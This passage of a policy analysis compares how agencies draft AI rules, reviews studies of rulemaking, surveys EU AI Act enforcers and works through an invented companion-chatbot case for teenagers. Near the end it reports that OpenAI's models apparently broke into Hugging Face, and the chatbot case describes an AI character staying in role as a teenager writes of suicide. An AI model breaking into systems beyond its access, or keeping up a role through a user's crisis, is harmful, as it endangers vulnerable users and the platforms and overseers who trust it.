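Of the ten rules, five fit the expectations, two fit partly and three do not. That is only slightly better than guessing "pre-approval" every time with no knowledge of the agencies, which would have been right four times and partly right once. The ten rules are also not a random sample, and they were public before anyone wrote down the expectations, so the score is weak evidence about AI rules in general.

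The three misfits are more informative than the total. Japan's police had a mission of public order and wrote a licensing scheme, while MIIT had a mission of growth and wrote binding standards. The third misfit is NHTSA, which relies on crash reports and recalls, whereas the FDA, also an American safety regulator, checks products before sale. If safety regulators were expected to work like NHTSA, the FDA and the European aviation agency would become the misfits. A duty to keep people safe doesn't determine which approach an agency takes.

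The FDA and NHTSA may differ partly because they regulate different hazards. People notice when a car hits a barrier, but when diagnostic software misses a bleed on a scan, the doctor may miss it too, and then nobody counts the error. Waiting for reports is therefore riskier with diagnostic software, whatever the reviewers believe.

All three misfits disappear if the forecaster looks at an agency's daily work rather than its mission, as the contrast between the Chinese and Japanese police suggested. This method is better but easy to abuse, because every agency has several routines and someone who has seen the rule can pick the one that matches. China's police also run driving examinations, so a forecaster could have used their routines to predict a Japanese-style permit as easily as a system of violations.

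Legal powers are the strongest rival explanation to culture in five of the ten rows, including two of the three misfits. Elected leaders' priorities are the strongest in none, although they could reasonably tie with the employers in South Korea's row, because its government wants a larger AI industry.

### Studies that count rules and comments

Larger studies would be a better test than ten hand-picked rules, but few record anything about the agency that wrote the text. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) compares five AI laws, bills and orders on eleven metrics. These include enforcement, sanctions and whether the text adapts older law, but not which agency drafted the text.

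*Mapping the Rise of Bureaucratic AI Governance*, an April 2026 conference paper, uses descriptive and computational text analysis of American federal rulemaking to examine how ideology, authority and capacity shape the scope and content of AI rules. Authority roughly corresponds to legal powers, and ideology overlaps with elected leaders' priorities. Capacity matters separately, because an agency without enough reviewers may write guidance even if the law allows it to require permits. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho examined the government's capacity by assessing how well federal agencies had carried out three binding AI laws.

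A study that compares agencies only on ideology, authority and capacity tests the other explanations for their rules, but does not test culture directly. If two agencies matched on all three and still wrote different rules, culture could explain the difference, but so could the hazard they regulate or anything else the researchers had not measured. Published texts also leave out the options officials considered and dropped, which would be the best evidence of what they preferred.

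Schwab and colleagues counted provisions in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU. In June and July 2026, five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They kept those that define general-purpose AI or respond to its particular risks, and sorted the provisions into risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. When a full search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. The final set had 101 instruments with 382 provisions.

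A quarter of the instruments (25) apply to a single sector such as finance, health or elections, and they contain 97 of the provisions. They all come from ten jurisdictions, and the other ten have no such rules. Older bodies also do most of the regulating in every jurisdiction. Of the 144 public bodies that the texts name, 113 existed before they had any role in AI, and 29 of those still have no formal AI mandate.

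These older bodies tend to regulate the companies they already supervised. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, so the country's only duty to report them is in the financial supervisor's voluntary guidelines, and it applies only to financial companies. Existing reporting channels that are reused for AI often keep their old triggers, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported to anyone, however serious it is.

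One would expect this if agencies carried their old habits over to AI, but also if they had no such habits and simply used their existing powers over the firms they already knew. Schwab and colleagues offer the reliance on older institutions as a hypothesis for later research. They coded written duties and formal powers, which can give a misleading picture of behaviour. A Japanese expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so a text that counts as soft law may work as a mandate. Their mapping also leaves out the United States and China, where seven of the ten rules in the table come from.

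*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests the theory that companies can capture a regulator by supplying so much technical evidence that nobody else can keep up. The researchers collected public comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI that ten US federal agencies had issued. After removing very short attachments, mass campaigns and other unsuitable files, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

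In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. This gives little support to the idea that companies overwhelm officials with evidence, at least through comments. The gap may exist partly because companies leave some of the citing to trade associations, which usually speak for them and cited legal sources at more than three times their rate.

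Industry can also lobby, testify to Congress and talk to the press. Tran and colleagues did not trace whether any comment changed a final text, or compare one agency's response with another's. A study of culture would have to examine how two agencies responded to the same argument.

### How far culture can be separated from legal powers

Legal sociologists and economists tend to distrust cultural explanations altogether. *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue* applies their reasoning to disputes over damaged cargo in New York and Rotterdam. Even if companies in the two ports hold the same beliefs about the law, they may behave differently because trade is organised differently and because they have different ways to punish an unreasonable partner without going to court.

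Legal powers and habits often have the same origin, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Congress set up self-certification in 1966, the new system needed engineers who could write tests and investigate defects. Sixty years of that work have produced habits that closely match the statute. Likewise, an FDA reviewer's caution and the FDA's power to refuse a device both come from the job of keeping dangerous products off the market. An agency may also ask the legislature for more of the powers it knows how to use. Even a very large sample of rules is therefore unlikely to show what share of the result comes from culture.

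Cases where an agency did not use its full powers help somewhat in separating culture from legal limits. MIIT left its L2 standard optional, South Korea held back its investigations and the US Coast Guard imposed modest fines. The law let each of them go further, so legal limits cannot explain their restraint. Officials' habits might, but so might pressure from ministers or industry.

Schwab and colleagues found that financial supervisors in Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and South Korea all issued their AI rules as guidance to firms they already supervised, but under different kinds of law. Israel's guidance came under money-laundering law, the Emirates' under consumer protection, Britain's under rules on operational resilience, and South Korea's under ordinary financial supervision. Schwab and colleagues attribute the guidance's force to the existing relationship between supervisor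 and firm. That looks like evidence that habit shaped the guidance, though the supervisors' power still plays a part, since a bank in the Emirates that ignores its central bank risks its licence.

Draft statutes are better evidence of culture than rules made under an existing law, because a ministry preparing a bill can ask for powers it doesn't yet have. Japan's police proposed a permit for L4 vehicles, though they could have proposed a penalty for each violation. Their experience of licensing therefore limited them much less than the 1966 statute limits NHTSA. Reusing a familiar procedure also saved training and money, but such savings are a large part of what makes a procedure a habit.

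## Deciding which agency should write, approve and investigate

Officials tend to reuse procedures they know, so a legislature that assigns an AI product to an agency also chooses part of the rule, often by accident. A ministry volunteers or happens to have a relevant team, and the bill then describes the problem as that ministry sees it.

### Six steps from harm to agency

A legislator can avoid this by settling the questions in a fixed order:

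1. Name the harm in a sentence that includes a victim. "Risks from AI in transport" could belong to anyone, but "a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus and hits a child" narrows the choice.
2. Pick the kind of rule that suits the harm before anyone mentions an agency. It matters whether an official could see a breach, and whether a test could predict how the product behaves in use.
3. Find an agency that already does similar work, and check that it has used its powers on companies of a similar size.
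4. List what that agency will overlook. Complaints it has closed without action are a good place to look.
5. Give each gap to a named body that has the power and the money to deal with it.
6. Write down who decides if the bodies disagree, how long they have, and what happens to the product in the meantime.

A rule for settling disagreements between agencies can easily be left out. Suppose a road authority wants to stop a robotaxi service and an industry ministry wants it to continue. Without such a rule, the service keeps running while they argue, so the ministry gets its way. But if the service needs a licence that lapses unless both agencies renew it, the road authority can stop the service by refusing to renew.

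*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scores American federal agencies on five traits that seem useful for regulating advanced AI, including expertise (the share of staff with doctorates) and enforcement (fines on companies in the S&P 500 share index). The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ranked in the 98th percentile overall but only the 48th for fines on large companies. A legislator who admires the commission's licensing might therefore want another agency to take enforcement action against a trillion-dollar AI developer, although the commission may have had few large companies to fine.

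The scores are too crude for choosing a regulator. The FDA got zero for attention to uncertainty because the measure counts words in an agency's regulations, yet FDA reviewers weigh uncertain trial results every day. Anderson-Samways and colleagues meant the scores to help researchers find case studies.

### Five ways to share the work

Governments rarely give a whole AI problem to one body. The arrangements differ most in who can settle a disagreement.

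| Arrangement | Example | Who settles a disagreement | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency with co-signers | China's chatbot rules | The lead agency drafts, and the others bargain before signing | The lead agency's old procedure shapes the rule |
| Coordinating committee | Japan's committee on L4 services | Nobody, since each authority keeps its own permit | Officials discuss obstacles that none of them can remove |
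| New AI agency | Spain | The agency, within its own remit | It takes years to build and knows little about each industry |
| Existing regulators under common principles | United Kingdom | Nobody below ministers | Some harms fall between regulators |
| One law with national enforcers | EU AI Act | The European Commission and the courts, slowly | Countries may enforce the same text differently |

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply them within their own powers and did not put them into law. The data protection, competition, communications and financial regulators already had a joint forum, but it cannot overrule any of them.

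The British approach started quickly and kept decisions with people who know the industry. It works less well when the existing law assumes something that AI has changed. Parliament had to pass a separate statute for automated vehicles, and the Home Office has consulted on one for facial recognition. The Online Safety Act also left a gap for chatbots. In November 2024 the communications regulator, Ofcom, said the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other. A private conversation with an invented character could fall outside it, and in February 2026 the government promised to close the gap.

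Germany decided against creating a new agency. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024), a German foundation, had warned that the time needed to build one could weaken supervision during its important first phase. The foundation considered four existing bodies and ruled out two, the cartel office and the cybersecurity office, because they lacked the independence that the AI Act requires. Spain avoided this delay by setting up its agency in 2023, two years before the EU's deadline.

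### Who enforces the EU AI Act

The AI Act is close to a natural experiment, because 27 governments had to choose enforcers for the same law. Each must name at least two kinds of authority (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026). A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on sale and acts against those that break the rules. A notifying authority accredits the organisations that test certain high-risk systems before sale. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself.

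The deadline for naming them was August 2025. By June 2026 nine states had named both kinds, 12 had got part of the way and six had named neither, according to a list kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Germany's law took effect six weeks later. The main choices were:

| Main authority | Countries | How it began |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms regulator | Cyprus, Lithuania, Slovenia, Germany | Germany's runs a help desk and takes complaints; Lithuania has launched trials in which companies test AI under supervision |
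| New agency | Spain, and Poland if its bill passes | Spain's could impose fines from August 2025 |
| Cybersecurity agency | Italy | It took the job in October 2025, under the first national law to implement the Act |
| Data protection authority | Luxembourg (proposed) | Its draft law was still pending in June 2026 |
| Minister for enterprise | Hungary | The government appointed the minister by decree in 2025 |
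| Consumer protection authority | France (proposed) | It would coordinate existing authorities |
| Several existing bodies | Finland, Ireland | Finland's law took effect in January 2026; Ireland named 15 bodies |

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counted 72 authorities in 30 European countries and found that two thirds of the countries spread enforcement over existing bodies. That share depends on how "centralised" is defined. The paper classes the Netherlands and Germany as centralised, but the Dutch draft law gives the work to ten authorities, and the German regulator calls its own arrangement "hybrid". The law firm CMS reports a far larger total in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, presumably because it counts every body that governments notified to the Commission.

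Governments have been more willing to concentrate approval than market surveillance. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that early plans centralised the notifying authorities but split market surveillance among several agencies. This makes sense, because accrediting a few testing organisations is a small, specialised job, while AI systems are sold in every industry.

### Is the same text already producing different enforcement?

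Germany's AI regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also oversees energy, postal and rail networks. On its first day in the role, its president called it "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem" (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It has promised a regulatory sandbox, where smaller companies in particular can test AI under supervision, and it runs an online tool that estimates how risky a system is under the Act.

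That tone may come more from the government than from the regulator's habits. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, promised "lean AI supervision" focused on the needs of the economy, heise's *AI Act* reported. The German law covers both surveillance and support for innovation.

Spain's agency, AESIA, started with a harsher reputation because it can impose fines of up to €35 million (El Plural, *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar*, 2026). But its public manner in September 2026 was much like Germany's. Its director said in an interview that AI was not out of control and needed more transparency to earn trust (summarised in Economía Digital, *El director de la Aesia*, 2026). That month, AESIA also received Polish and Lithuanian officials who wanted advice on applying the Act (esRadio, *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania*, 2026).

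Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, behaved differently. In September it warned a company that was considering an AI tool to screen job applicants (*La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, 2026). In October the AEPD (2026) announced warnings to two town councils over plans for video surveillance with AI functions. The clearest contrast on this evidence is therefore between the AEPD, which is applying a law it has enforced for decades, and another Spanish agency that is explaining a new law, though press announcements are limited evidence for judging either agency.

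There is so little to compare mainly because the high-risk rules were postponed to December 2027. Until then, national authorities mainly have the Act's bans and transparency duties to enforce, and the transparency duties date only from August 2026. Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality* attributes the delay to late technical standards, late Commission guidance and governments' failure to name authorities on time. The countries that were slowest to choose an enforcer therefore helped delay the evidence on whether that choice matters.

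A fair comparison will be possible in 2028, when a telecoms regulator in Germany and a cybersecurity agency in Italy both have to judge software that ranks job applicants. If enforcement habits affect these judgments, the Italian agency is likely to ask first about tampering and data leaks, while a data protection authority such as Luxembourg's would be more likely to begin with the applicants' rights. Results may differ even within Germany. The German technology association Bitkom warns in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* that the 16 federal states could apply the Act unevenly to AI used by their own public bodies.

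### Signs of a bad division

When two agencies each require a permit for the same risk, companies send them similar files and may get opposite answers. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to expand its paid driverless service in San Francisco. Eight days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

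When no agency is responsible for a harm, the gap usually shows when people have nowhere to complain. Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people that they are talking to AI. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Danes had no national route for complaints when the rule took effect and that Denmark had not appointed a supervisor. The Future of Life Institute lists a Danish law that named a supervisor in 2025, so that law may not cover the newer duties.

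A rule copied from an old procedure covers the old hazard in detail and the new one only briefly. China's safety assessment for companion chatbots, for example, has no separate category for emotional dependence. A start date that keeps moving or was never fixed is a sign of a promoter that is slow to act. South Korea, for example, suspended fines for "at least a year".

### A companion chatbot for teenagers

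In this invented case, a 15-year-old girl talks to a chatbot character for three hours every night. She knows it is an AI, the company's advertising is accurate and none of the messages is illegal. She sleeps badly and stops seeing her friends. One night she writes that she wants to die, and the character stays in role when it answers, as the company designed it to.

The two harms in this case are dependence that grows over months and a bad answer in a crisis. Testers can check for bad crisis answers before launch by simulating conversations with distressed teenagers. Dependence needs monitoring after launch, because no laboratory test will show what six months of nightly conversation does to someone.

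Even the crisis test can miss rare failures. If a company runs 1,000 simulated conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the same calculation that gave 275 million miles for driverless cars. If two million teenagers use the app and one in a thousand mentions suicide in a given week, that is 2,000 conversations and up to six bad answers every week. One in a thousand is plausible, given that OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates is 630,000 people.

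The rule would depend heavily on who wrote it:

| Agency | Rule it would probably write | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Identify users, keep logs and report threats | Dependence, since nobody has committed an offence |
| Consumer agency | Disclose that the character is AI and make no false safety claims | A truthful company whose product is harmful |
| Health product regulator | Pass a crisis test before launch | Slow harm, and apps that claim no health purpose |
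| Industry ministry | Follow guidelines and complete a self-assessment | Companies that ignore the guidelines |
| Data protection authority | Check ages and justify the use of conversations | A harmful conversation that the company stores lawfully |

The last row has a precedent. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not check ages properly, and in 2025 it fined the developer €5 million. Italy has since put its cybersecurity agency, which has no history of acting against chatbots, in charge of the AI Act.

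A reasonable division would have the consumer agency write the main rule, because it covers sellers of every size and parents already complain to it. The legislature would have to let the agency order design changes even when a company has misled nobody. If that is politically impossible, a product safety regulator should lead instead. The rule should cover any chatbot that many minors use, whatever the company calls it, since Adam Raine was talking to ChatGPT, a general assistant. Chatbot characters could not claim to be human or pressure a minor to stay, and they would have to break character in a crisis. Companies would report how many minors use the service for more than two hours a day, and the agency could demand changes if the number rose.

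A health regulator would write the crisis test with clinicians, and app stores would offer the chatbot to minors only after it passed. The developer could then release updates under a plan agreed in advance, as makers of medical AI do with the FDA. Investigators with no power to fine would examine deaths and serious self-harm. England already has a body that investigates failures in health care without assigning blame. The data protection authority would decide who may read a dead or injured teenager's conversations and for how long.

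If the health regulator fails a chatbot, the chatbot should stay closed to minors until it passes. The consumer agency should decide everything else within 30 days. The industry ministry could object in public but not veto the decision.

In the United States, the legal argument also favours rules about design. In a lawsuit over a chatbot linked to a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal judge treated the whole chatbot as a product and was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that its output was speech, as Hilbert recounts. A rule that a chatbot character must drop its role in a crisis fits that reasoning better than a list of forbidden topics, although higher courts may disagree.

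This division has serious drawbacks. A company would deal with four bodies, and testing costs would burden small developers most. Adults would have to prove their age. Some companies would close their characters to teenagers rather than comply, as ByteDance and Alibaba closed user-built characters in China. Some teenagers would then lose a companion that had helped them or move to an unlisted app with no safeguards. The health regulator would have to hire people who understand chatbots, probably by taking resources from its other reviews. The two-hour measure is also a guess, because time spent is only a rough sign of dependence.

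### One AI regulator or many

The best argument for a single AI regulator is that few officials can evaluate an advanced model. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Divided among 27 countries, they would come to little more than one person each. A flaw in a general-purpose model can also appear in a bank, a school and a car on the same day, and three separate regulators might each mistake it for a local fault.

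But an AI regulator does not replace existing regulators. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, on a German consultancy's blog, argues that data protection authorities usually matter more to companies that use AI than the Bundesnetzagentur does. A hospital that buys diagnostic software would still answer to the medical regulator. A single regulator would also give the industry a single target for lobbying, and the industry already lobbies over which agency is chosen. BDI, the main federation of German industry, preferred that a special chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur, rather than data protection authorities, oversee AI that affects fundamental rights. Companies may simply want consistent decisions, but legislators should ask whether those companies also expect more lenient enforcement.

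Centralisation does not guarantee speed either. The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September, a month after gaining its powers (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). By October it was facing criticism over the pace and staffing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Yicai reported in August that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

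Where a new body sits within government also matters. Mills describes an American bill, introduced in September 2026, that would create an AI Safety Board with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The board would be part of the Department of Commerce, which exists largely to promote American business, so the board could face the problems of a dual mandate.

The case for one body is much stronger for general-purpose models than for the products built on them. A central technical body should evaluate the models and lend its staff to other agencies, which would keep the rules for cars, medical devices and chatbots. The central body should also take any complaint that no other agency accepts, and have the power to assign it to one within a fixed time. In the chatbot case, the central body would test the underlying model once, and the health regulator would only need to check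 how each app uses it.
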